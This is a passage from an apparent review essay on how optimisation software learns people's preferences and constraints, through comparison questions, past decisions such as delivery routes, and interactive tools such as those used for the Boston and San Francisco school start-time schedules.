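On the PC problem, the new method needed about as many questions as the Choice Perceptron but ended with a better plan. On the routes, it needed less than a third as many, although the paper's text says "half the queries". Both parts of the method contributed. The Choice Perceptron needed 29 questions with only the new way of choosing questions, and 25 with only the new way of learning. The clusters were also important, because without them 98.3% of the comparisons were between similar routes and the final regret was 13.5%.

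The gain in speed was much larger. With 20 stops, the Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds on average to choose a question, and the new method took 0.004 seconds. With 100 stops, the Choice Perceptron reached the five-minute limit, while the new method took 0.05 seconds, after up to 20 minutes of preparation.

The simulated users were easier to learn from than real dispatchers would be. Their utility was linear and they answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to allow indifference, so the software was fitting almost exactly the process that produced their answers. The routing users also resembled one another, because each user's five weights came from a distribution that kept them all close to one fifth. The software would be as fast in real use, but the satisfaction figures may not hold.

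### Thirty people and a Sudoku

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study with real people. An explanation step shows why a Sudoku cell must contain a certain number, using some of the numbers on the grid and some of the rules. There are usually many valid explanations, and the shortest is not always the clearest. In one example, an explanation with four numbers and three rules is harder to follow than one with eight numbers and one rule. The software had to learn each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a dozen features, such as how many row rules an explanation uses.

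The Choice Perceptron often offered a second explanation that was no better than the first on any feature, so it learned nothing from the user's answer. MACHOP fixes this by requiring the second explanation to be better on at least one feature. It also varies the features that seem important or that it has rarely tested, and rescales features so that large counts don't outweigh small ones. With simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time, MACHOP cut regret on Sudoku from 2.0 to 0.4 times the cost of the best explanation.

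Thirty people then answered up to 50 questions for each method. To test what the software had learned, the researchers showed people its explanations for a new puzzle next to the shortest ones. After 10 questions, people chose MACHOP's explanation 25.2% of the time and the shortest one 52.2%, with no preference in the remaining cases. After 30 questions, they chose MACHOP's 70.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the Choice Perceptron's in the same test. After 50 questions, MACHOP's figure had changed little, and the Choice Perceptron's had fallen to 38.8%.

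These results support the claim that people can teach software their preferences through comparisons, but they also suggest that "a few" comparisons can mean about thirty. After ten answers, the software did worse than a simple default that requires no questions. Results also varied widely between people. After 30 questions, one participant chose MACHOP's explanations 30% of the time and another 91%. No participant had to live with the outcome, as Ben has to live with a night shift. The volunteers were also unusually patient, each judging around 400 pairs, including those in the test, in 45 to 90 minutes.

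### When a question is worth the trouble

A busy manager may prefer a slightly worse roster to another question. In the roster example, if the software puts Ben on nights without asking, the manager loses nothing when w is below 0.5 and 2w − 1 points when it is above. If all values of w are equally likely, she loses a quarter of a point on average, so the question is worth asking only if it annoys her less than a quarter of a point of staff dissatisfaction would.

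*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) builds this trade-off into a planner. Its main example is a robot tour guide that may meet each visitor too few times to learn their tastes by watching them. A visit to a pub is worth 40 points to a sociable visitor and 20 to anyone else. The guide can ask about tastes during the tour, but each question lowers the plan's score, as walking to the next landmark does. The planner produces a plan that branches on the answers and includes a question only if the better choices that follow add more to the score than the question takes away.

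They compared this planner with one that never asks and uses average tastes. Asking questions reduced total cost by 6.6% to 9.9% across four kinds of task. The tour guide reduced cost by 8.5% when it could ask at any point, but by 7.4% when it could ask about a type of landmark only while standing at one, by which time part of the tour was over. In both the tour and a bartending task, the visitors and customers with the fewest likes gained most, because plans based on average tastes suited them worst. All the data were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how much questions annoy real people.

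### Learning rules from yes and no

Comparisons show what people want, but the software may not know the hard constraints either. In constraint acquisition, it learns them from examples of plans that do or don't satisfy them. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes QuAcq, a method for people who can't state the constraints but can recognise a plan that breaks one.

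Suppose the software has been given the rule that each person works one shift, but not the rule about Chen's rest. It starts with nine candidate rules, each barring one person from one shift. It shows the manager a plan with Ana late, Ben on nights and Chen early, and she rejects it. Three candidates could explain her answer, one for each person. The software then shows her only part of the plan, Ana late and Ben on nights, and she accepts it. This rules out the candidates for Ana and Ben, so the rule must be that Chen can't work early. If she also accepts two complete plans that between them cover the other six candidates, the software has established from four answers that this is the only rule.

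Partial plans are essential because, with complete plans alone, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. QuAcq repeatedly splits a rejected plan roughly in half, so the number of questions needed to find a broken rule grows only with the logarithm of the plan's size. A small logic puzzle with 27 rules still took about 177 questions in total, and a Sudoku, with 810 rules between pairs of cells, took about 6,850. If people can point to the part of the plan that is wrong, or name the rule, the software can skip much of the search.

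QuAcq assumes that every answer is correct and that the true rules are among its candidates, but neither assumption is safe on a ward. If the manager rejects a plan because Ben dislikes nights, the software will record his dislike as a prohibition. If the real rule depends on yesterday's shift and the candidate rules refer only to today's, the software can't learn it.

*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions by starting from five correct solutions. The software looks for patterns that hold in all five, but some of these are coincidences. For instance, if the numbers on the diagonal all differ in every example Sudoku, it will wrongly infer that they have to. To test an inferred rule, the software builds a solution that breaks it and asks the user whether that solution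 is valid. If the answers suggest the rule is wrong, the software also tests versions that cover fewer variables, in case part of the rule was right.

This took fewer than 900 questions on Sudoku, compared with 6,672 for an earlier method that started from nothing. On a nurse-rostering problem, the paper reports both 275 and 423 questions for what appears to be the same setup. The final model accepted every valid roster in a sample of 100. Without the stage that tests the suspected rules, the model accepted at most a third of the valid rosters, so a manager would have lost most of her options to rules that nobody had made. With 50 example rosters instead of five, the full method needed 75 questions.

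A program that already had the correct rules answered all these questions. Simonis (2026), in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, observes that research on asking questions relies on a "hypothetical user", and that work on examples that contain errors is recent and still lacks a clearly defined, realistic use. His tool learns from solutions and non-solutions of several sizes, so its rules still apply when the number of orders or staff changes. It also describes the rules in ordinary language, so a manager can reject any that make no sense. Somebody must still label every example correctly.

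## Learn from the decisions people already make

The volunteers who judged Sudoku explanations had to answer about thirty questions before the software did better than a simple default. A dispatcher who has planned deliveries in the same town for years has already made thousands of choices, and her old plans are on file. Supporters of the second view want software to learn from those plans. This takes none of her time, and the plans may record knowledge she couldn't list if asked.

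*Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) reports that route planners usually either change the software's plan or adapt an old one that worked. The planners know where drivers like to have lunch, which customers to serve early and which drivers will accept extra stops. Drivers know where to park and which streets are too narrow. Software that only minimises distance ignores all of this. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022) calls writing such knowledge down explicitly an insurmountable task. Whether the planners' changes improve the plans is disputed.

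### Working backwards from a plan

Inverse optimisation means inferring the objective or constraints under which observed decisions would have been optimal. An ordinary solver goes from an objective to a plan, and inverse optimisation goes the other way. Suppose that a plan x costs θ·x, which is each decision variable multiplied by its own weight and then added up. If the constraints are known, the observed plan x̂ is optimal under the weights θ when

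θ·x̂ ≤ θ·x for every feasible plan x

One decision therefore gives as much information as several questionnaire answers, because it shows a preference for the chosen plan over every other feasible plan. On the day when the rest rule keeps Chen off the early shift, for example, the manager might pick the plan with a total of 10 over the one with a total of 9. The software can then infer that w, her weight on the worst-off person in the earlier mixture, is at least 0.5, as it did when it asked her.

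Real decisions are less consistent, and often no weights make all of them optimal. The software can then look for weights under which they are nearly optimal, by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the weights fit. The obvious loss is the gap between the chosen plan and the best plan under the same weights:

θ·x̂ − min θ·x

This loss can be zero even when the software has no basis for choosing between plans. Suppose that on four such days the manager picks the plan with a total of 10 three times and the one with a total of 9 once. At w = 0.5 the two plans tie, so both count as optimal and the loss is zero. In routing, the same loss is zero if every road has a weight of zero, because then every route is optimal.

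Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, avoid these useless answers with a stricter loss:

θ·x̂ − min [θ·x − d(x, x̂)]

Here d(x, x̂) is the number of decision variables on which the two plans differ. The loss is now zero only if the observed plan beats every other plan by a margin that grows with d. In the roster example, the manager chose one plan on three days and the other on one day, which pushes w above 0.5, towards the plan chosen more often.

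### Learning what each link costs

In a routing problem, each decision variable is 1 if the route goes directly from one particular stop to another, and θ holds the cost of each such link. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues start with the straight-line distances as costs and then go through the past routes in random order. For each route, the software

1. temporarily adds 1 to the cost of every link the driver used and subtracts 1 from every other link;
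2. asks an ordinary solver for the cheapest route, x*, under these altered costs;
3. goes back to the unaltered costs, lowers those of the links that only the driver used and raises those of the links that only the solver used.

The third step is

θ ← max(0, θ − η (x̂ − x*))

This is almost the Choice Perceptron's update, with η again as the step size and the driver's route in place of the user's preferred plan. The temporary change in the first step enforces the margin by making the driver's own links look slightly worse than they are, so the solver picks the driver's route only if it is clearly the best. Since the altered problem is still an ordinary routing problem, a company can use the same solver for learning and planning.

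### Counting which stop comes next

Canoy and Guns proposed a simpler method in 2019, and *Learn-n-Route* extends it. The software counts how often each stop came directly after each other stop in past plans. Suppose a van went from the bakery to the school on eight days and from the bakery to the hospital on two. The estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The software then sets the cost of each link to

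cᵢⱼ = −log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from stop i to stop j. The link to the school costs 0.22 and the link to the hospital 1.61. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest route is the most probable one, and any standard solver can find it.

The software adds 1 to every link's count, because otherwise it could never choose a link that nobody had used. It also gives more weight to recent plans. In the best version, each plan counts 30% as much as the one after it. The software then mixes the learned probabilities with others based on distance, since pure imitation would ignore how far the vans drive.

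Canoy and colleagues tested the method on 201 daily plans that a small transport company had used over nine months. The software planned each test day using only earlier plans, and the researchers compared its plans with what the company had done.

| Weight on past plans | Stops assigned to a different route | Company's links missing | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (distance only) | 43.7% | 73.8% | 395 km |
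| 10% | 25.6% | 29.1% | 402 km |
| 20% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 413 km |
| 100% | 17.0% | 19.5% | 421 km |
| Company's own plans | 0% | 0% | 412 km |

Even a small weight on past plans removes most of the disagreement. The researchers recommend 20%, which gives about the same distance as the company's own plans, but they chose this figure after seeing the results and had data from only one company. Compared with planning by distance alone, the 20% mixture also cut solving time from more than an hour and a half per day to under four seconds.

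The method assumes that the next stop depends only on the current one. A version that used the last two stops was slightly better at grouping stops into routes, but it took more than 2,000 seconds per plan, while the simpler one took less than a second. During the nine months, the company also went from about 35 stops a day to about 25. Errors jumped on the first day after the change, but the version that gave more weight to recent plans recovered almost at once.

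These figures measure how closely the software copied the planners. At the recommended setting, more than a fifth of the company's links are still missing, and the data can't show whether the planners would have minded.

### The Amazon challenge

The largest public test of this approach was the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2021. Amazon's drivers often departed from the routes its software planned, and the organisers wanted methods to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a given set of stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round.

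The teams received 6,112 past routes from five American cities, with between 50 and 250 stops on each. The organisers had graded 2,718 of these routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. They tested the final models on just over 3,000 other routes, all graded high. The score for each predicted route was

sequence deviation × travel-time difference ÷ number of edits

Sequence deviation measures how much the order of stops differs from the driver's. The other two terms come from a procedure that edits one sequence until it matches the other, with larger penalties for edits between stops that are far apart. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and each team's final score was its average over the test routes.

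The five best scores on the leaderboard were 0.0248, 0.0353, 0.0391, 0.0436 and 0.0484. Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services scored 0.0374. They report that, on the training routes, a neural network trained only to find short routes scored 0.11. Their own method scored 0.0116 on those routes when they gave it the order in which the driver had visited the delivery zones, which are small planning areas that Amazon defines and labels with codes such as C-17.3D. Most of the difficulty was therefore in predicting the order of the zones.

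Zones suit methods that learn from repetition, because the same zones recur in home deliveries while individual addresses rarely do. Canoy and colleagues therefore switched their transition probabilities from stops to zones in their 2022 paper. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues applied inverse optimisation to zones, then used penalties to make the route through the individual stops follow the chosen zone order. In its general form, their method scored 0.0535, which would have placed it 11th. They then added penalties for breaking patterns that they and some of the contestants had noticed in the zone codes. For example, drivers tended to finish one area before starting the next, and successive codes usually differed by a single step, as when C-17.2D follows C-17.3D. These penalties lowered the score to 0.0302, which would have placed second, although by then the contestants had published their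 methods. With only a fifth of the training data, the score was 0.0334.

The winning team, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, relied even more on human observation. According to Wu and colleagues, the team studied the past routes, wrote five or six constraints based on what they saw, and had the solver penalise routes that broke them. Knowledge that drivers can't list may be easier for somebody else to list after studying their routes.

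It is also unclear whether the routes reflected the drivers' knowledge or Amazon's. Wu and colleagues found that training separate models for different locations made little difference to their scores on the training routes, so they treated zones with the same code as identical, even when the zones were in different cities. A model that ignores the city can't account for local parking or narrow streets. Much of what it learned was probably the order built into Amazon's own codes, which the drivers largely followed. Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, similarly suspect that methods of this kind work well when optimisation software helped to plan the original routes, and would predict much less accurately when it didn't.

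### Five minutes longer

The challenge rewarded similarity to the drivers' routes and gave no credit for saving time. Mesa and colleagues object that a company also wants cheap routes, and that copying drivers need not produce them. They compared three routes through one set of stops from Amazon's data. The fastest route their solver could find took 172 minutes of travel, and the route in Amazon's records took 177. A third route took 174.5 minutes and was more like Amazon's than the fastest one was. They propose giving decision-makers a range of compromises, so that the company can see how much travel time each gain in similarity adds.

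The extra five minutes might be wasted, or they might make the route safer or easier. The travel times are also Amazon's estimates. If a driver knows that a certain street is always blocked in the morning, the 172-minute route may actually take 180 minutes, and his detour may be faster. It is also unclear who chose the 177-minute route, because the paper's text says that a driver performed it, while the caption says that Amazon planned it.

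### Preference or constraint?

When the manager picked the roster with a total of 10 over the one with a total of 9, the software inferred that she put a weight of at least 0.5 on the worst-off person. That inference assumed she could have chosen either roster. But she may care only about the total and know that Ben has no childcare that night. In that case, she can't use the roster with a total of 9, because it puts Ben on nights, and 10 is the lowest total of the rest. Her choice is exactly optimal under both explanations.

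The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a rise in night pay lowers Ben's dissatisfaction with the night shift from 6 to 4. The plan with Ben on nights now has a total of 7 and a worst score of 4, both lower than in any other feasible plan. If the software has learned that the manager protects the worst-off person, it will put Ben on nights, and if he really has no childcare, nobody will cover the shift. If the software has learned that Ben can't work nights when in fact he can, it will keep him off them, and the team's total dissatisfaction will be three points higher than necessary.

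More past rosters help only if some come from days when the two explanations lead to different plans. Even then, a hundred rosters that never give Ben a night shift would fit a very high dissatisfaction score and a hard constraint equally well. They would also fit a manager who favours Ben, and the software would then copy that favouritism. Canoy and colleagues call for human oversight of their method to avoid unwanted bias.

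Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues assume that the constraints are known and that only the costs must be learned. Any limit missing from the model therefore ends up in the costs, as if it were a preference. In a side experiment in *Learn-n-Route*, the researchers removed the limits on vehicle capacity, and the learned costs still produced plans closer to the company's than planning by distance did. The company had made its past plans for real vans, so imitating them carried over some of the limit. But on a day with unusually large orders, the software could overload a van because its model has no capacity limit.

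Asking "Can Ben work nights at all?" would quickly distinguish between the explanations. The first two views work well together here, since past decisions can narrow down what the software needs to ask. Canoy and colleagues mention asking the planner questions during route construction as future work.

### Assuming only that past decisions were reasonable

Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, proposes a way to use past decisions without working out why people made them. The method assumes only that the decisions were close to optimal. His main example is a company that wants to improve the range of products in one of its shops. The shop's manager knows the local customers, but the company has only the sales figures.

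The shop can stock four products, priced at $2, $10, $31 and $40. When it offered the $10 and $31 products, half the customers bought each, for an average revenue of $20.50 per customer. When it offered the $2, $31 and $40 products, half bought the $2 product and half bought the $40 product, for an average of $21. The shop is now considering whether to offer the $10, $31 and $40 products together.

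Many different patterns of customer preferences are consistent with the sales figures, and together they form the uncertainty set. A cautious company would judge the new range by the worst pattern in the set. In that pattern, everyone who used to buy the $40 product switches to the $10 one, everyone else buys the $31 one, and revenue falls from $21 to $20.50. No range beats $21 under every pattern, so the company changes nothing.

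However, if the worst pattern were true, the manager could have earned $35.50 by offering just the $31 and $40 products and selling each to half the customers. She would have missed an improvement of more than two thirds. A company that trusts her judgement can therefore set this pattern aside.

Sturt makes this precise with a ceiling, η, on the best revenue that the shop could possibly have earned. The reduced uncertainty set leaves out every pattern under which some range would earn more than η. The nominal curve of a range shows its guaranteed revenue for each value of η. These are points on the curve for the new range:

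| Ceiling on the best possible revenue | Shortfall of the old $21 range, at most | Guaranteed revenue of the new range | Change from $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 47.5% | $20.50 | −2.4% |
| $33.78 | 37.8% | $21.00 | 0% |
| $30.00 | 30.0% | $22.10 | +5.2% |
| $26.25 | 20.0% | $23.19 | +10.4% |
| $23.88 | 12.0% | $23.88 | +13.7% |

The company only has to judge whether the manager's best range was within about 38% of the optimum, not exactly how much it trusts her. If so, the new range is sure to earn more, and if not, the company loses at most 2.4%. Sturt thinks most companies would switch.

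His main theorem gives the most that such a belief can be worth. In a game where the company picks a range and an opponent picks the customers' preferences to hurt the company, the company can guarantee at most $21 per customer if it has to move first. If the opponent moves first and the company can respond, the company gets at least $23.88. The most a belief in the manager can add to the guarantee is exactly the gap between these amounts, here about $2.88 per customer, so the belief adds nothing if the order of moves makes no difference.

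The theorem requires that finding the worst case for a fixed plan be a convex problem. Roughly, any blend of two possible preference patterns must also be possible, and a plan must never do better under the blend than it does on average under the two patterns.

The shop meets this condition, because a blend just means that some customers follow one pattern and some follow the other.

Sturt also tried the idea on 20 randomly generated road networks with uncertain delays. Here the belief comes from somebody like an emergency dispatcher, who doesn't know where the floods are but is confident that even the best route will be slow. The belief could improve the guarantee in 19 of the networks. In those 19, the guaranteed worst-case travel time was on average 1.39 times as long without the belief as with the strongest version the data allowed.

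Both tests are small and artificial. A real manager would have offered more than two ranges, and the sales would be less tidy. The belief may be wrong even if the manager is skilled because, as Sturt notes, she may have been trying to increase market share instead of revenue. His method also takes the list of feasible plans as given, so it doesn't solve the problem of constraints that nobody entered, such as Ben's childcare. If the manager avoided a plan because of such a constraint, her roster will look further from optimal in the model than it really was, and a company that trusts her may discard the true scores.

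## Let people steer the search themselves

A questionnaire and the old rosters may both miss Ben's childcare problem, but he will probably mention it as soon as he sees his name on the night shift. Supporters of the third view think many requirements are discovered this way. People struggle to list everything a plan must satisfy, but they quickly notice what is wrong with a plan in front of them. Dantzig's vinegar diet is one example, and the 15 modellers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed described similar experiences with clients, although we have only the modellers' side.

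On this view, software should above all let people quickly try a change and see its consequences. Researchers call this interactive optimisation. A person looks at each plan and changes the goals or constraints, and the software then solves the problem again.

### Five rounds with the roster

The manager solves the model, shows people the plan, hears an objection, adds or relaxes a constraint, and solves again. With Ana, Ben and Chen, this might go as follows:

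| Round | What the manager changes | Best plan | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Ana late, Ben night, Chen early | 7 |
| 2 | Ben has no childcare, so she rules out nights for him | Ana late, Ben early, Chen night | 10 |
| 3 | Chen has an exam the next morning, so she rules out nights for him too | Ana night, the others in either order | 13 |
| 4 | Ana refuses to work nights | No feasible plan | – |
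| 5 | She pays for a babysitter and drops Ben's constraint | Ana late, Ben night, Chen early | 7 |

In the fourth round, the three refusals form the minimal conflict described earlier, so the manager has to relax one of them. She ends up with the roster she started with, but now she knows that it requires a babysitter, an option nobody had considered before the first round. She can also see from the totals what each rule costs and compare that with the babysitter's fee.

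Ben's objection adds a new feature to the model, unlike an answer to an elicitation question. But someone who knows about the problem has to see the plan. A manager who checks the roster by herself will miss the problem unless Ben has told her about it.

The loop is also useful when people know their goals but can't say how strictly to apply them. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe their work on school zones in San Francisco, where families would choose among the schools in their zone. No map could meet the district's ideal constraints, such as exact racial balance between zones. Staff couldn't say in advance how much imbalance they would accept, because that depended on what they would have to give up. So the researchers drew maps, let staff adjust the limits, and redrew the maps.

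Only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them, but a map with 18 zones placed many more pupils in schools within half a mile of home. Each map took a lot of computing, so the researchers first solved a coarse version with 59 neighbourhoods and used the result as the starting point for a search over smaller areas.

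### Waiting for the other team

A manager who has to write to a modeller after every objection won't get through many rounds. Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin analyse this problem in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025), using a mathematical model of how policymakers and researchers work together. In the model, the policymakers need the researchers to solve the problem, but the researchers have to learn its goals and constraints from the policymakers. The paper concludes that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team more productive. Delarue and his colleagues told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, that investing in better interactive tools is therefore more important than investing in faster algorithms.

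Suppose the manager needs 20 rounds. In each round, she spends an hour judging the plan, the modeller spends two hours changing the model, and the solver runs for half an hour. Her request also waits two working days in the modeller's inbox, and the new plan waits two working days in hers. The 20 rounds take 70 hours of work and solver time, plus 80 working days of waiting. A solver that finishes in 30 seconds would save almost ten hours but wouldn't shorten the waiting.

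Letting the manager change the constraints herself removes the waiting and the modeller's 40 hours, leaving 20 hours of her time and 10 of the solver's. A faster solver is now worth having because it cuts the total from 30 hours to just over 20 and lets her try an idea while she still has it in mind.

However, a manager can work independently only with the controls that somebody has built for her. If the screen has no box for "cannot work nights", she has to take Ben's objection back to the modeller. A tool with a few simple controls is quick to use, but it helps least with unexpected requirements, which are the best argument for interactive optimisation.

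### Boston, 2017

Delarue and Martin had already worked on school start times in Boston, where most schools still used start times set in 1990. A district that staggers its start times can use each bus for several schools, so changing one school's time affects the buses for others. Teenagers benefit from starting later. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that 74% of the city's high school students started before 8:00, and that poorer students tended to start earlier than others.

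The district began consulting residents about their broad values in 2016. Four goals emerged: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and using money saved on busing for classrooms. A separate survey asked which start times people preferred. The answers varied widely, even within a single school, and fewer people replied at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Satisfying individual preferences was also very expensive, since one extra point on the researchers' satisfaction score could require dozens more buses.

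The researchers' model chose a start time t for every school s, with an objective of the form

minimise Σ a(s, tₛ) + Σ b(s, tₛ, r, tᵣ)

The first sum runs over schools and the second over pairs of schools. The value a is high if a time is bad for that school, for example an early start for teenagers. The value b is low if the two schools' times and locations let one bus serve both in turn. It works like the extra penalty for giving Ben a Monday night shift followed by a Tuesday early shift. To find a good schedule, the software picks a few schools at random, works out their best times while keeping all the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves.

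The researchers explored tens of thousands of compromises between the goals, and the district chose one. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it would also have saved $12 million a year, but 85% of schools would have had a new start time, with a median change of one hour.

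In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the reform. Parents then packed committee meetings, and city councillors and civil-rights leaders warned that the new hours would put lower-income families' jobs at risk, as Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* recounts. About two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the plan.

UVA Darden describes the vote as approval of the new schedule, but Bertsimas and colleagues say the committee approved the criteria that future start times should meet. If they are right, the episode is good evidence for the third view, since everyone on the committee could agree on the goals while many families could not accept the timetable those goals produced. None of the four goals was to keep changes small, and the protests showed how much that mattered. The model also had the least data on poorer families, who had answered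 the survey least often and whose jobs the critics were worried about.

The protests may also have happened because families who stood to lose an hour in the morning knew what they wanted, and no schedule could have given it to all of them. An interactive tool can reveal such a conflict earlier, but it can't satisfy the families who lose out.

### San Francisco, 2021

San Francisco's chief of school operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. A new state law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by July 2022. Before the pandemic, the city's schools had started at 19 different times, which made it hard to share buses. With three permitted times and 133 schools, there are about 3 × 10^63 possible schedules.

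This time the researchers aimed for schedules that were "good enough" instead of the best. They used a much simpler approximation of bus costs, which let the software produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet, where policymakers ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted and saw the best options that satisfied them. By April 2021, the district had its new start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30.

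Simplifying the bus model leads to schedules that need more buses, though the San Francisco figures don't show how many more. In a simulated district in the Boston study, spreading bus trips evenly over three start times required 151 buses, and also taking into account which trips fitted together reduced that to 136. A district might reasonably pay for a few extra buses to get a schedule that people will accept.

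The redesign covered all 133 schools, but not all of them changed their start times, although accounts of the project often give that impression. A press release from the district, SFUSD (2021), lists 48 schools whose start times stayed the same, nine that moved by less than 10 minutes, 18 by 15 to 30 minutes, 37 by 40 to 50 minutes, and 15 by an hour or more. Of these 127 schools, 62% changed their start times. The district expected to save about $3 million a year on transport, while Delarue and his co-authors later put the saving at more than $5 million.

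### What parents thought a year later

In spring 2022, the district emailed a voluntary survey to families and staff at elementary and K-8 schools (K-8 schools teach children up to about age 14). INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 people, though the paper's abstract gives the number as about 27,000.

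A more detailed student research poster, *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), reports only 6,304 responses, mostly from parents, including 531 with the satisfaction question left blank. Those 6,304 responses are about 23% of 27,000, and response rates at individual schools ranged from under 10% to almost 50%. The 27,000 may therefore be the number of people invited.

Average satisfaction with the new times was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It depended heavily on whether parents got the time they wanted:

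| Start time the parents received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these averages cover the same people as the overall one, between 39% and 63% of respondents had their first choice. Satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute that a school's start moved later, so a 50-minute delay was associated with a drop of about a point and a half. African American and American Indian respondents were slightly below neutral on average, at 2.98 and 2.90. When Patel adjusted the results for groups that were less likely to reply, the average rose by at most 0.04.

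A score of 3.26 is mild approval, which is respectable for a change that was bound to disappoint many families. But respondents rated only the new times, so the score doesn't show that they preferred them to the old ones. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* implies that they did when it credits the project with improving satisfaction. The survey also left out families whose children attended only high schools, although the law was largely meant to help teenagers.

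### How much credit the tool deserves

It is tempting to treat the two cities as an experiment in which only the software changed, but much else was different:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a schedule | 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Who explored the options | Researchers, for the district | Policymakers, with a spreadsheet |
| State deadline for later starts | No | July 2022 |
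| Recent routines | In place for decades | Broken by the pandemic |
| Schools with a new start time | 85% | 62% |
| Result | Withdrawn | In use from August 2021 |

The legal deadline meant that opponents couldn't simply demand the old schedule for middle and high schools. Because of the pandemic, San Francisco's schools hadn't used their normal timetables for more than a year, so many families had to rearrange their mornings anyway. Delarue himself called the reopening an opportunity to start with a clean slate. Either the deadline or the pandemic could have made the reform much easier, even without new software.

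San Francisco's changes were also smaller, with a median of 40 to 50 minutes among the schools that moved. The tool may have helped, because officials could see how much each option would disrupt existing routines. It is equally possible that more of the city's schools already started close to one of the three permitted times.

It is also unclear who steered the search. UVA Darden describes policymakers using the spreadsheet, whereas *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which bases simulated conversations on the San Francisco problem, lists parents and principals among the users. This matters because families stopped the Boston plan. If only officials used the spreadsheet, it could have helped them anticipate objections, but it gave families no more control than they had in Boston.

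In Boston, a good algorithm and a unanimous vote were not enough. San Francisco shows that a district can go from a first phone call or email to a complete schedule in about four months when its own staff can test the options. We can't tell from these two cases how much of that time the spreadsheet saved, or whether the schedule would have survived without the deadline.

### Giving the planner a strategy

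People can also steer a search by suggesting how to look for a good plan, without changing what counts as good. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, tested this at MIT with 36 people, mostly students. Each participant worked on two problems, flying passengers between cities and pointing satellites at targets, with 30 minutes per problem to devise a strategy and write a plan.

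One participant tried to have every passenger meet in the same city, and another avoided sending a plane to any city twice. Two experimenters translated such strategies by hand into soft preferences in PDDL3, the planning language described earlier, taking about three minutes per strategy. They could translate 53 of the 72 strategies, but the rest, such as advice to "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague. The planner incurred a penalty of 20% of the problem's estimated cost for ignoring a strategy, so it could still reject bad advice.

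Each problem came in three versions, and a different group of 12 people worked on each. Lower costs are better:

| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, basic | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Flights, with quantities such as fuel | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Flights, with timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, basic | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, with quantities such as fuel | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
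| Satellites, with timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average for the four harder versions, where the improvement was statistically significant. Across all six versions, the average is 8.2%. The strategies clearly helped the planner, but even with them its plans cost more than people's own in five of the six versions, and twice as much in one (last column).

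The researchers chose problems that a person could solve in half an hour. Strategies would be more valuable on problems too large to solve by hand if the same advice worked there, but the experiment didn't test whether it does. No participant revised a strategy after seeing the planner's answer, and participants relied on experts to translate what they had written.

### Keeping people's changes

Designers of interactive software have to decide how it treats a person's edits when it solves again. Suppose the manager swaps Ben and Chen in the roster with a total of 7, without entering a reason, and the total rises to 10. If she then updates an unrelated detail and presses "solve", the software will put Ben back on nights, because nothing in the model has changed to favour her version.

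She could lock Chen's night shift as a hard constraint, but then the software would keep it whatever happened. Wang and Turiel (2026), in *Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design*, describe a softer method from the software company Databricks, which uses it to assign customers to salespeople. Leaving out some details, the system chooses assignments to

maximise Σ (αq + βc + γk) x − penalties

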